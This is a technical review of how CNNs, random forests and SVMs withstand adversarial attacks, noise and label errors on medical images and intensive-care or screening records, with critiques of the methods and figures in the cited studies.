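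The study used 3,297 images of benign and malignant lesions and trained against PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The final test doubled the budget to 4 and used two of the four attacks that normally make up AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, FGSM | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
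|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.94 | 0.00 | 60.15 | 82.73 | 27.88 |
| DenseNet121 | 89.55 | 0.30 | 70.15 | 85.61 | 46.97 |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15 | 0.00 | 70.15 | 66.36 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03 | 0.00 | 46.52 | 80.76 | 7.42 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.73 | 12.73 | 82.27 | 81.21 | 73.79 |

ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design ideas from transformers, performed best by far. After adversarial training, it kept 73.79% accuracy under attack and lost only about five percentage points on clean images. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, which are designed for efficient computation, gained almost nothing from the training. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that architecture strongly affects security and that networks designed for mobile devices are especially hard to defend.

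The other networks' results make the full ranking doubtful. After adversarial training, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 were all more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, although an attack should not improve accuracy. The networks may have learned to recognize the attack's pattern, which depends on the correct label and can therefore reveal it. On clean images, EfficientNet-B2's accuracy of 46.52% is lower than the roughly 55% it would get by calling every lesion benign, and the AUCs of ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2 are below 0.5. Training seems to have failed outright for these networks. All five used the same settings in a single run, so other settings might have produced a different ranking. The ConvNeXt result is more believable because its accuracy changes little between clean images, FGSM and PGD, then drops somewhat under AutoAttack, as expected with a stronger attack.

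## The models compared on patient records

Attacks designed for images, and some tests with random noise, need extra rules before their results on patient records are informative. The fields of a record have meanings, so shifting them slightly can produce a record of a patient who could not exist. Images don't have this problem, because an image with every pixel shifted slightly is still an image.

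### What makes a change to a record realistic

The rules are of four types, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, define for tabular data in general:

- Some fields are fixed. An attacker who can alter a laboratory result may have no way to alter the patient's age.
- Each field has a valid range.
- Each field has a type: continuous, whole number or category.
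- Some fields are related. In a credit record, the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts.

Suppose an attacker alters the record of an invented intensive-care patient without following these rules. The attacker scales every field to run from 0 to 1 and applies FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, which moves every field by a tenth of its range.

| Field (assumed range) | Original | After FGSM |
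|---|---|---|
| Age (16 to 96) | 71 | 63 |
| Emergency admission (0 or 1) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Planned admission (0 or 1) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lowest heart rate on first day (20 to 180) | 88 | 104 |
| Highest heart rate on first day (40 to 240) | 96 | 76 |
| Height in metres (1.40 to 2.00) | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Weight in kg (40 to 180) | 68 | 54 |
| BMI (15 to 65) | 23.5 | 28.5 |

In the altered record, the patient's lowest heart rate is above her highest. Her admission is coded as 0.9 emergency and 0.1 planned, and her BMI is listed as 28.5 although her height and weight give 17.4. Hospital software could reject this record with a few simple checks, so a model's error on it is poor evidence of a security problem.

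Such rules are never complete. A record can satisfy all of them and still combine laboratory values that no doctor has seen together. Records that cover a patient over time need further rules, because a lifelong diagnosis shouldn't disappear at the next visit.

A valid change can also be impossible for any model to resist, so some loss of accuracy under attack is unavoidable with patient records. If an attacker lowers a creatinine result from 3.0 to 1.0 mg/dL, the patient's kidneys are still failing, but a model that relies on creatinine can't detect the failure.

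### How constrained attacks keep a record valid

A gradient attack needs the rules in numerical form. Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it. The penalty is max(0, a − b) for the rule a ≤ b and |a − b| for the rule a = b. In the invented record, the penalty before any scaling is 104 − 76 = 28 for the heart rates and 28.5 − 17.4 = 11.1 for the BMI.

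Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, build these penalties into a version of PGD called CAPGD. CAPGD subtracts the penalties from the loss the attacker wants to raise, so each step has to mislead the model without breaking the rules. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, starting with long steps and halving them when the loss stops rising.

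After each step, CAPGD also repairs fields that are determined by others. It would replace the invented patient's BMI of 28.5 with 17.4. But that is 6.1 below the original value, or 0.12 of the range, which exceeds the budget of 0.1. A final check would reject the record, and the attacker would have to change the height or weight by less. Relations between fields can therefore restrict an attacker much more than the budget alone does.

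CAPGD needs a gradient, so it can't run on a random forest. The second attack, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's outputs. It selects the altered records that best meet three aims: causing a wrong prediction, staying close to the original record and satisfying the rules. The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first because it is fast, then runs MOEVA on the records for which CAPGD didn't cause an error.

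These refinements make the attacks much more effective. TabNet, a neural network for tables, correctly predicted 79.7% of the deaths in a set of intensive-care records. An older gradient attack called LowProFool left that figure unchanged, and an earlier constrained version of PGD lowered it only to 76.0%. CAPGD lowered it to 10.2% and CAA to 5.3%. Without the adjustable step length, CAPGD lowered it only to 42.3%.

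The scoring explains part of this gap. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid record as a failed attack, so a network can appear robust because the attack produces impossible patients. This resembles gradient masking, and a search-based attack can sometimes overcome it. On a table of network traffic with 360 relations, CAPGD fooled none of the five networks on any record, while MOEVA, which uses search, reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero.

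### Measuring whether a change is noticeable

A valid record may still look suspicious. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, measure this in four ways:

- Proximity is the Euclidean length of the change.
- Sparsity is the share of fields that the attacker changed.
- Deviation compares the change with the usual correlations in the data. If systolic and diastolic pressure normally rise together, raising one and lowering the other counts as a large deviation. Beyond a statistical threshold, the record counts as an outlier.
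- Sensitivity divides each field's change by that field's standard deviation and adds up the results. A change of 5 units is then more conspicuous in sodium, which varies little between patients, than in the platelet count.

He et al. ran five gradient attacks on logistic regression and three neural networks across eleven tabular datasets, with random Gaussian noise as the baseline. FGSM and PGD usually fooled the models but made conspicuous changes to the data. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, best balanced fooling the models with keeping the changes hard to notice.

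On the only medical table, which had 569 breast-cancer cases and 30 numerical fields, even DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both make small changes to the data, produced outliers in 67% to 93% of cases. A simple statistical check might therefore catch most of them. On a table of electricity prices, the Carlini-Wagner attack produced outliers in at most 9% of cases.

The combined score is less reliable than the four measures it combines. Lower scores mean a less noticeable change, and the combined score is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on its lowest value. An attack that scores 0.69 on three measures, which is the score for changing every field, and 0.01 on the fourth has a combined score of 0.04. It is therefore rated much less noticeable than an attack that scores 0.30 on all four, whose combined score is 0.30. The benchmark also lacks a test with human readers. Simonetto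 and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier measures of noticeability, and used the L2 norm instead.

### Fitting a record to a convolutional network

A CNN's filters combine neighbouring values, which makes sense in an image because neighbouring pixels usually show the same structure. The columns of a table have no natural neighbours. If heart rate, creatinine and age are adjacent columns, the filter (−1, 2, −1) computes twice the creatinine minus the heart rate and the age, which has no clinical meaning. Reordering the columns changes the filter's result, but it doesn't affect the output of a Gaussian-kernel SVM or the splits in a random forest.

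One solution is to draw each record as an image. Iqbal, Mukta and Hasan (2022), in *A Dynamic Weighted Tabular Method for Convolutional Neural Networks*, print the record's values as text on a blank canvas and train standard image networks on the result. Fields more strongly associated with the outcome to be predicted, such as a diagnosis, get more space. On a 128-by-128-pixel canvas, a two-character field with half the total weight gets 8,192 pixels, and its digits are 64 pixels high. The least important fields shrink, or are left out if there is no room. Iqbal and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95% on six standard tables.

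When values are printed in an image, a small change in a value can alter more digits than a large one. A rise in creatinine from 1.99 to 2.00 changes all three digits, although the clinical difference is negligible, while a rise from 1.00 to 9.00 changes only one. Assay noise could therefore alter the image a great deal, or not at all if rounding removes it before printing.

Pixel attacks such as FGSM would be unrealistic here because they add grey specks that no printed record contains. A realistic attacker would have to try different field values and redraw the image each time, which requires a search such as MOEVA. None of the noise and attack experiments on records described below includes a CNN, so they provide no evidence of how robust a CNN is on records, and the CNN results on medical images can't provide it either.

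### Noise in autism screening data

*ASD-Bench* (Singh, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tested a random forest and several other models on answers to a ten-question autism screening questionnaire, each coded 0 or 1. The data cover 2,514 children, 818 adolescents and 736 adults, and the researchers kept a fifth of each age group for testing. The labels come from the questionnaire, not a doctor's diagnosis, so high accuracy doesn't mean that a model can diagnose autism.

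Singh and colleagues altered the test records in three ways, each at three strengths. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers at random. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 and clipped the results to between 0 and 1. They also set the one, two or three most important answers to 0. The robustness score is 1 minus the average drop in accuracy over all the tests. They call the tests adversarial, but they did not search for the change that would mislead the model.

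The tuned forest scored 0.922 for adults, 0.900 for children and 0.955 for adolescents. XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, scored 0.837, 0.815 and 0.924. TabPFN scored lowest for all three groups, with 0.833, 0.763 and 0.815. It is a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, and it uses the training records as context for each prediction.

The score gives equal weight to the three kinds of change, so the published figures can be used to calculate how much accuracy the models lost to flips and removals alone. The table gives the drops in percentage points, and a negative drop means that accuracy rose. The last three columns are calculated from the scores and the noise results.

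| | Noise, adults | Noise, children | Noise, adolescents | Flips and removals, adults | Flips and removals, children | Flips and removals, adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| XGBoost | 24.3 | 34.4 | 15.2 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Simple neural network | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| TabNet | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| TabTransformer | 24.3 | 33.2 | 11.6 | 12 | 18 | 7 |
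| FT-Transformer | 24.3 | 31.4 | 23.2 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| TabPFN | 26.4 | 38.2 | 34.1 | 12 | 16 | 11 |

The random forest loses almost no accuracy under Gaussian noise, while several other models lose a quarter or more of theirs. But its advantage over XGBoost comes entirely from this test. Under flips and removals, the two perform equally well for adults, and XGBoost does better for children and adolescents.

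Thresholds halfway between 0 and 1 would explain why the noise doesn't affect the forest. The strongest noise pushes an answer of 1 below 0.5 only about 5% of the time, and the weakest almost never does.

The large drops are harder to explain. TabPFN classified every adult in the test set correctly before the noise was added, then lost 26.4 points of accuracy. About 26% of the adults had a positive label, so calling every adult negative would produce about the same drop. XGBoost and the two transformers, also perfect before the noise, lost almost as much. XGBoost has no layers, so its drop doesn't fit Singh and colleagues' explanation that deep networks amplify small changes from layer to layer. The software may instead have caused the drops, for example by treating an answer of 0.9 as 0.

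This kind of noise is also unrealistic for the questionnaire, because a yes-or-no answer can't take a value like 0.9. A wrongly ticked box is a flip, and the forest has no consistent advantage against flips or removals. These results should apply better to errors in diagnosis codes than to assay noise, which would be better tested on a table of continuous laboratory values. All the figures come from a single split of the data, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

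ASD-Bench does not include an SVM, but the formula for noise in a Gaussian kernel gives a rough idea of how noise would affect one. With ten fields and γ = 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would lower the bump around each support vector by about 9% before clipping, which would probably change few predictions. With γ = 1, it would lower each bump by 56%.

### Attacks on intensive-care records

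*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how attacks affect a forest alongside neural networks. One of its three data sets, WIDS, contains 91,713 records of patients admitted to intensive care, with 186 fields and 30 linear relations between fields. The task is to predict whether each patient will survive. About 8.6% died.

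The attacker tries to make a patient who died look like a survivor. The researchers measure recall, the share of these patients for whom the model still predicts death. The attacker can change a record by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. If the fields run from 0 to 1, as is usual for such attacks, the attacker can move one field by half its range, or 100 fields by a twentieth each. Switching a yes-or-no field would exceed the limit, because it is a change of 1. The results would then apply to measurements such as laboratory values, but hardly to diagnosis codes.

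The table gives recall in percent. The figures for MOEVA alone on the five ordinary networks come from Simonetto and colleagues, whose networks had identical recall before the attack. For the two tree models, CAA amounts to MOEVA.

| | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA alone | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 49.3 | cannot run | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 80.4 | cannot run | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| STG | 77.6 | 64.2 | 68.8 | 63.6 |
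| RLN | 77.5 | 62.1 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 50.7 | 59.4 | 50.3 |
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 47.5 | 59.2 | 46.0 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 7.9 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| TabPFN | 70.7 | 49.2 | – | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | – | 30.5 |

The random forest kept only 22% of its original recall under MOEVA, compared with 44% for XGBoost and between 78% and 89% for four of the five ordinary networks. Only TabNet was more fragile. Having no gradient therefore did not protect the forest from this search, and most of the networks withstood it better even though they were also open to gradient attacks.

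Part of the forest's weakness may come from its decision threshold. The forest missed half of the deaths before any attack, yet it had the highest Matthews correlation of the nine models, a measure based on true and false positives and negatives. This suggests that it predicted death only when its score for death was fairly high. A high threshold makes a death easier to hide, because the attacker doesn't have to lower the score as far. With a lower threshold, the forest would probably keep more of its recall under attack but raise more false alarms.

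The ranking also depends on the data. On the other two data sets, about phishing websites and loans, only STG kept a higher recall than the forest under CAA. STG, a network that learns which fields to ignore, was the most robust model on all three data sets. A hospital can't assume that a model that is robust on another organization's data will also be robust on its own.

### Whether the forest faced a strong enough attack

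The MOEVA attack searches among 186 fields without using the forest's thresholds. In the experiments it ran for 100 generations, which isn't always enough. On the network-traffic data, RLN's accuracy was still 94.0% after 100 generations of MOEVA but fell to zero after 1,000.

Djilani and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, testing each model on records altered to fool the others. On the loan data, the forest's recall was 27.5% under the direct attack but 6.5% on records altered to fool VIME, a different kind of model. The direct attack must therefore have missed many valid changes that would have fooled the forest, so the forest's apparent robustness on loans was largely due to a weak attack.

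On the intensive-care records, attacking the forest directly did slightly more damage than any attack transferred from another model. The forest's recall was 11.0% under the direct attack, 11.9% on records altered to fool TabNet, and between 27.7% and 47.2% on records altered to fool the other models. An attacker who can't query the hospital's forest could therefore do nearly as much harm by training a TabNet on similar data. Records altered to fool the forest, however, did not change the recall of RLN or STG.

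An attack that uses the forest's thresholds could lower the 11.0% further. The exact search that finds the smallest change for a forest could add the 30 relations as constraints, because all are linear. It is unclear whether this search would finish in a reasonable time on 186 fields.

The study includes no SVM, so its results can't be used to rank a forest against one on the same clinical table. The kernel-machine results on phishing, marketing and income data don't give a consistent ranking either, since the order changed from table to table. The experiment would be unusually easy for a linear SVM if the categories stay fixed and the other fields can take any value in their range, because finding the worst valid change is then a convex problem that standard software solves exactly. The distance |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ would still be a safe lower limit on the change needed to flip a prediction, because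 rules on which changes are valid can only make the attacker's task harder. For a Gaussian SVM, CAPGD could follow the gradient, but with a narrow kernel the gradient may lead away from the boundary, so a fair test would also need MOEVA.

### Training on altered records

Simonetto and colleagues also retrained the five ordinary networks on records altered by PGD. On the intensive-care data, TabTransformer's recall rose from 45.9% to 65.1% under CAA and from 75.5% to 77.3% without an attack. RLN's recall under attack rose from 60.9% to 66.6%. But the recall of STG, the most robust network before retraining, fell from 63.8% to 45.2% under attack and from 77.6% to 62.6% without one.

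TabNet appears to have gained most, with its recall under attack rising from 5.3% to 58.4%. But its recall without an attack also rose, from 79.7% to 98.4%, which would happen if the retrained network predicted death for most patients. Such a failure can't be detected from recall alone, so a test of this kind has to report false alarms too.

For TabPFN and TabICL, Djilani and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and replaced some of the training records it uses as context with attacked ones. This raised recall under CAA from 30.8% to 51.5% for TabPFN and from 30.5% to 54.7% for TabICL, with almost no change in recall on unaltered records. Overall accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 85.4% for TabPFN and from 83.6% to 81.5% for TabICL, so most of the gain is probably real. Neither study hardened the random forest, for which robust splits would be the natural method to try.

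## The models compared on medical images

A CNN takes an image directly, but a random forest or an SVM needs the image converted to a row of numbers. Some developers use the pixel values, so a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels becomes 49,152 columns. Others measure features such as the texture of a region, or use the outputs of a trained CNN's layers. A result from one kind of input doesn't carry over to another, because the same change to the image affects each kind differently.

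### Pixels or features

If a feature is the average brightness of 400 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level shifts it by only about 0.05 levels, but an attacker who brightens every pixel by one level shifts it by a full level. Using such a feature instead of single pixels therefore protects a forest much more against noise than against attack.

A CNN can magnify a small change to an image as it passes through the layers. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked VGG-16 on small colour photographs and measured the change at each layer relative to that layer's response to the original image. The change averaged 1% at the first layer they measured and 65% at the fifteenth. A random forest trained on features from the last layers would therefore receive a large change even when the image looks the same,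 and its robustness would depend heavily on the network.

The attack budgets for features and pixels aren't comparable either. Even if a forest withstands a change of 0.1 in every feature, we still need to know how far an attacker can move those features by changing pixels. Some combinations of feature values may not correspond to any image, just as some altered records describe impossible patients.

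### Photographs of COVID-19 tests

In *Machine Learning-Based Quantification of Lateral Flow Assay Using Smartphone-Captured Images*, Davis and Tomitaka (2025) gave all three models the raw pixels of photographs of COVID-19 home tests. The test line on these kits gets stronger with the amount of coronavirus protein applied. The researchers used seven known amounts, from 0.074 to 7.4 nanograms, and a control without protein, with three kits for each. They photographed the 24 kits many times with one phone in an evenly lit box. The models had to assign each photograph to one of the eight amounts, including zero.

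The CNN was a small network based on LeNet-5. The random forest and SVM used their software's default settings, including a Gaussian kernel for the SVM. Over ten runs, the average accuracy was 0.831 for the SVM, 0.937 for the forest and 0.958 for the CNN. The CNN's lead was statistically significant over the SVM but not over the forest. Tuning the SVM might have narrowed its gap with the CNN, since an SVM's performance depends heavily on C and γ.

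Davis and Tomitaka then added Gaussian noise to the photographs, with standard deviations up to 50, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale. At 50, the forest's accuracy fell from 0.937 to 0.655, while the CNN's fell from 0.959 to 0.931. The forest's drop was already statistically significant at a standard deviation of 5.

The researchers trained the models on the noisy images. The experiment shows that a CNN can learn to read test strips from very grainy photographs and that a random forest has trouble doing so. It doesn't show how well a model trained on clean photographs handles grainy ones, and a CNN might do much worse in that case. The researchers left the SVM out of the noise test because of its lower accuracy, so the ranking under noise covers only the CNN and the random forest.

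They also ran no attack, and the CNN's small loss under noise is no evidence that it would resist one.

### The same kit in training and testing

The accuracies may also be too high because the training and test sets may have included photographs of the same kits. The researchers put 80% of the photographs in the training set and 20% in the test set, and the paper doesn't mention keeping all photographs of a kit together. If they split by photograph, nearly every kit was in both sets. Even the amount with the fewest photographs had 98, or about 33 per kit, and a random split would put all 33 in the training set less than once in a thousand times.

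A model could then recognize a kit by a smudge or by the exact position of its line, and give the right answer without judging the line's strength. Consistent with this, the CNN classified some photographs of the 0.074-nanogram tests as 0.74 nanograms, skipping the two amounts in between. A model that relied only on the line's strength would be more likely to confuse neighbouring amounts. Such errors could have other causes, but a new test that keeps all photographs of each kit on the same side of the split would show whether the CNN was recognizing kits.

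Leakage of this kind would probably raise all the clean accuracies, but perhaps not equally. If the forest gained more than the other models from fine details that identify a kit, noise would remove that advantage, and part of its drop to 0.655 would come from losing those details rather than from reading the line less accurately.

The number of photographs is also doubtful. The paper gives a total of 2,586 but lists ten counts for eight classes, and the pair 362 and 245 appears twice in a row. Without the repetition, the eight counts add up to 1,979. That would make the data set about a quarter smaller than stated, but it wouldn't change the ranking.

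### Why noise might hurt the forest more

Davis and Tomitaka attribute the CNN's advantage to its ability to extract features, including features of the noise. A related explanation is that the forest compares single pixels with thresholds, while the CNN's filters combine neighbouring pixels. Nobody has tested this explanation on these photographs.

Suppose the test line darkens each pixel it covers by 20 levels, and a tree's threshold lies halfway, 10 levels from either value. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 then puts the pixel on the wrong side of the threshold 42% of the time. A filter that averages 25 pixels of the line reduces the standard deviation to 10, and the error rate of a threshold on the average falls to 16%. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the error rate to about 2%.

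The forest also averages, because its trees vote. If 100 trees each used a different pixel of the line, the majority would be right about 95% of the time, almost as often as the average of the same pixels. Voting alone should therefore recover most of the loss in this simple case. But distinguishing eight amounts takes a sequence of tests. If a tree uses five, each with a 58% chance of being right, it gets all five right only about 7% of the time. The errors may therefore come more from the length of the sequences than from the use of single pixels.

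If this explanation is right, smoothing or shrinking the photographs first should help the forest. Shrinking from 128 to 16 pixels wide replaces each block of 64 pixels with one, and if the program averages the block, noise of 50 falls to about 6. On photographs without added noise, the forest was as accurate at 16 pixels (0.942) as at 128 (0.937), while the CNN's accuracy at 16 pixels was only 0.673. A forest might therefore be far more accurate on small noisy photographs than the published figure suggests, but the noise test used only the largest size.

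On the autism questionnaires, by contrast, Gaussian noise hardly affected the forest, probably because the noise rarely pushed an answer across one of its thresholds. In an image, noise of 50 intensity levels can easily exceed the contrast of a faint line, so neither result holds for patient records or images in general.

### Wrong labels in the training set

Experts who label medical images disagree, which also introduces noise. Svensson, Hübler and Figge (2015) compared a forest with an SVM under this kind of noise in *Automated Classification of Circulating Tumor Cells and the Impact of Interobsever Variability*. They used 617 small microscope images of possible tumour cells from a patient's blood. Eleven observers, some of them experts, judged whether each image showed a tumour cell. Two observers agreed on 85% of the images on average, and all eleven agreed on 365.

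The researchers smoothed each image slightly, reduced it to 50 by 50 pixels and gave the classifiers the hue and saturation of each pixel, a total of 5,000 numbers per image. The forest had 500 trees, and the SVM used a Gaussian kernel.

For the 252 disputed images, the program used the label of a randomly chosen observer, drawn again for each of 50 repetitions. Two draws differed on 81 images on average, which implies that at least a fifth of the labels went against the majority. The researchers trained on undisputed images, disputed images or a mixture, in sets of about the same size, and always tested on undisputed images left out of training. Precision is the share of images classified as tumour cells that really were tumour cells, and recall is the share of tumour cells that the model found.

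| Training images | Forest accuracy | SVM accuracy | Forest precision | SVM precision | Forest recall | SVM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All undisputed | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Half disputed | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| All disputed | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The forest lost 4 points of accuracy and the SVM lost 15, plausibly because of how the models learn. A mislabelled image usually ends up on the wrong side of an SVM's boundary, where it becomes a support vector with the largest weight that C allows. It then pulls the score of every similar image towards the wrong class. In a forest, a mislabelled image tends to get a small box of its own in each tree whose resample contains it, and trees grown without that image outvote some of the resulting errors. A smaller C would limit the pull on the SVM, but the researchers describe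 choosing C and γ once, for accuracy on a subset of the data, and don't report adjusting them for the noisier labels.

Part of the difference may come from image quality rather than label noise. The disputed images were probably of lower quality as well as harder to label, and one that split the observers six to five was much fainter than the clear examples. A Gaussian SVM trained only on faint images has no support vectors close to a bright, obvious cell, so it might misclassify one even if every training label were right. Training on clear images with randomly flipped labels would separate the two effects.

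Noise in the test labels can completely hide the difference between the models. When Svensson and colleagues trained and tested on the whole data set, with one observer's labels at a time, both models had an average accuracy of 0.86, almost exactly the rate at which the observers agreed. A hospital that compared the models on such labels would see no reason to prefer the forest. The study did not include a CNN, so it doesn't show whether a CNN tolerates wrong labels as well as a forest does.

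### A CNN and a forest as an attack detector

Since a forest has no useful gradient, several researchers have combined one with a CNN to try to make the CNN harder to attack. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Chahid, Chahid and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to X-rays. The CNN takes the image as input, and a forest of 200 trees takes statistics calculated from the pixels. These statistics describe the shape of the brightness distribution, the spread of the image's energy over fine and coarse detail, and the roughness of the image. The final score is 0.4 times the CNN's output plus 0.6 times the forest's.

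The system classifies each X-ray as "clean" or "adversarial". Its AUC for this task was 0.919 under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.006 on the 0-to-1 scale, about one and a half brightness levels. An adversarially trained CNN had an AUC of 0.700. Neither AUC measures how well the model makes a diagnosis.

The comparison with adversarial training is of limited use because adversarial training is meant to keep a diagnosis correct despite an attack, not to detect the attack. The paper gives no diagnostic accuracy for either method, so it is unclear which would lead to more correct diagnoses.

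A fairer comparison is with the CNN alone, which had an AUC of 0.901 on the same detection task. Adding the forest raised the AUC by about 2 points. Across both attack strengths, the combined system raised 108 false alarms, compared with 138 for the CNN alone and 113 for the forest alone. Half the test images were attacked, but in a hospital where almost all X-rays are clean, most alarms from such a detector would be false.

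Chahid and colleagues state that the attack used only the CNN's gradients. The attacker did not try to deceive the forest or the combined score. Doubling the budget from 0.003 to 0.006 raised the combined AUC from 0.863 to 0.919, because the larger change was easier to detect. This suggests that the attack did little to avoid detection, since an attacker who wanted to go undetected would use the extra budget to make detection harder.

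Such an attacker doesn't need a gradient from the forest. The forest's input statistics are smooth functions of the pixels, so PGD can include a penalty for moving them away from their values in the original X-ray. CAPGD, the constrained attack on patient records, uses penalties in the same way to keep a record valid. If the statistics hardly change, they stay between the same thresholds in most trees, so the forest's output hardly changes either. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether this is possible within a budget of 0.006. Until someone tries it, the 0.919 applies only to attackers who don't know about the forest or ignore it.

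### Forests placed on top of a CNN

Ding and colleagues tried a closer combination in 2019. They trained a CNN, removed its last layers and used a random forest to classify images from the outputs of the remaining layers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unattacked images fell only from about 83% to 82.7% for AlexNet, an early CNN, and from 93.5% to 90.6% for VGG-16. The table gives the success rates of several attacks in percent.

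| Attack | AlexNet | AlexNet with forest | VGG-16 | VGG-16 with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, direct | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, transferred from the original CNN | – | 4.8 | – | 9.7 |
| ZOO | 89.7 | 5.4 | 86.8 | 3.6 |
| FGSM on a substitute model, ε = 0.1 | 47.2 | 44.9 | 70.3 | 69.7 |

The researchers conclude that the forest defends completely against white-box attacks. But the direct attack needs a gradient and ZOO tries to estimate one, so both attacks may have failed only because of gradient masking.

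The transferred attack is more informative but still weak. It stopped as soon as the original CNN gave the attacker's chosen wrong class, which leaves the image only just across that network's decision boundary, where a slightly different classifier can easily classify it correctly. The attack also counted as a success only if the forest gave that same wrong class, so any other mistake by the forest counted as a failed attack.

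In the last row, the attacker trains a substitute CNN on the answers of the system under attack, runs FGSM on the substitute and uses the resulting images against the original system. Any wrong answer counts as a success. The forest made almost no difference to the success rate. A budget of 0.1 allows changes of about 25 brightness levels, which a person would probably notice, but the forest also made almost no difference at 0.03. For AlexNet, the success rates at that smaller budget were 19.2% without the forest and 19.8% with it.

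Ding and colleagues also ran the Boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. With the forest, the average L2 distance between the final image and the original rose from 4.58 to 5.87 for AlexNet, but only from 5.66 to 5.74 for VGG-16. On handwritten digits it fell from 16.6 to 11.1, so the forest may have made the network easier to attack. The attack ran for at most 100 steps, so longer runs could change these distances.

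Cohen and Giryes (2021) later attacked a hybrid of this kind as a whole in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*. They made 256 randomly altered copies of each image, using changes such as rotation, blur and noise. A CNN scored all the copies, and a forest of 1,000 trees, trained on the scores of clean and attacked images, chose the class. They report that an SVM in place of the forest did worse.

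They ran a series of attacks, each taking account of more of the system. Ordinary PGD used only the CNN. A second version averaged the gradient over the altered copies. To attack the whole system, they trained a small neural network to imitate the forest and followed that network's gradient. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or 8 brightness levels.

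| | No attack | PGD on the CNN | PGD averaged over copies | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with copies and forest | 93.8 | 77.9 | 22.3 | 8.8 |
| Adversarially trained CNN | 86.6 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| Adversarially trained CNN with copies and forest | 84.3 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 82.8 |

Under a PGD attack that did not take the forest into account, the CNN with the forest had an accuracy of 77.9%, compared with zero for the ordinary CNN. When the attacker did take the forest into account, accuracy fell to 8.8%. Cohen and Giryes report this as a limitation and recommend combining the forest with adversarial training.

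Adding the forest to the adversarially trained CNN raises its lowest accuracy under this budget only slightly, from 71.8% to 73.2%. The figures in the last column are higher because the nominally stronger attack was evidently weaker than ordinary PGD against adversarially trained networks. It ran for only 10 steps, compared with 100 for ordinary PGD.

These photographs are not medical images, and the forest in the X-ray system takes statistics as input instead of CNN scores, so that system's detection rate may not fall as far. But the experiment shows that a forest's lack of a gradient gives little protection once an attacker can train a differentiable approximation of it. A medical hybrid tested only against attacks on its CNN could fail in the same way.

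### Images and tables in one study

None of the experiments described so far tests all three models on both images and tables. The closest is Woldeyohannes's master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It used IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of ready-made attacks, against SVMs, single decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. The data were the adult-income census table and images of MNIST digits, input as raw pixels. The thesis includes no CNN and no clinical data.

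The table below gives the share of predictions, in percent, that three attacks changed when any change of class counted as a success.

| Attack | Census, SVM | Census, forest | Digits, SVM | Digits, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, smallest step size | 86.7 | 61.5 | 3 | 76 |
| HopSkipJump, L-infinity | 86.7 | 71.9 | 91 | 87 |
| Boundary | 13.3 | 86.4 | 98 | 89 |

Judging by the ZOO attack alone, the random forest seems safer than the SVM on tabular data, and the SVM seems far safer on images. But HopSkipJump removes the SVM's advantage on the digits, and the Boundary attack reverses the models' ranking on the census data. A developer who ran only one of these attacks could favor either model, depending on the attack.

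The two odd success rates for the census SVM, 86.7 and 13.3, add up to 100. According to the precision and recall in the thesis, the SVM placed every record in the higher income group after ZOO or HopSkipJump, and every record in the lower group after the Boundary attack. Each attack therefore seems to have changed the classification of every record in one group and none in the other. The success rates mostly reflect how many people the SVM had originally placed in each group.

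The attacks had no common budget, so the shares don't show how large a change each model can withstand. HopSkipJump ran for only two iterations, which often leaves a change much larger than needed to fool the model. The digit results come from only 100 images.

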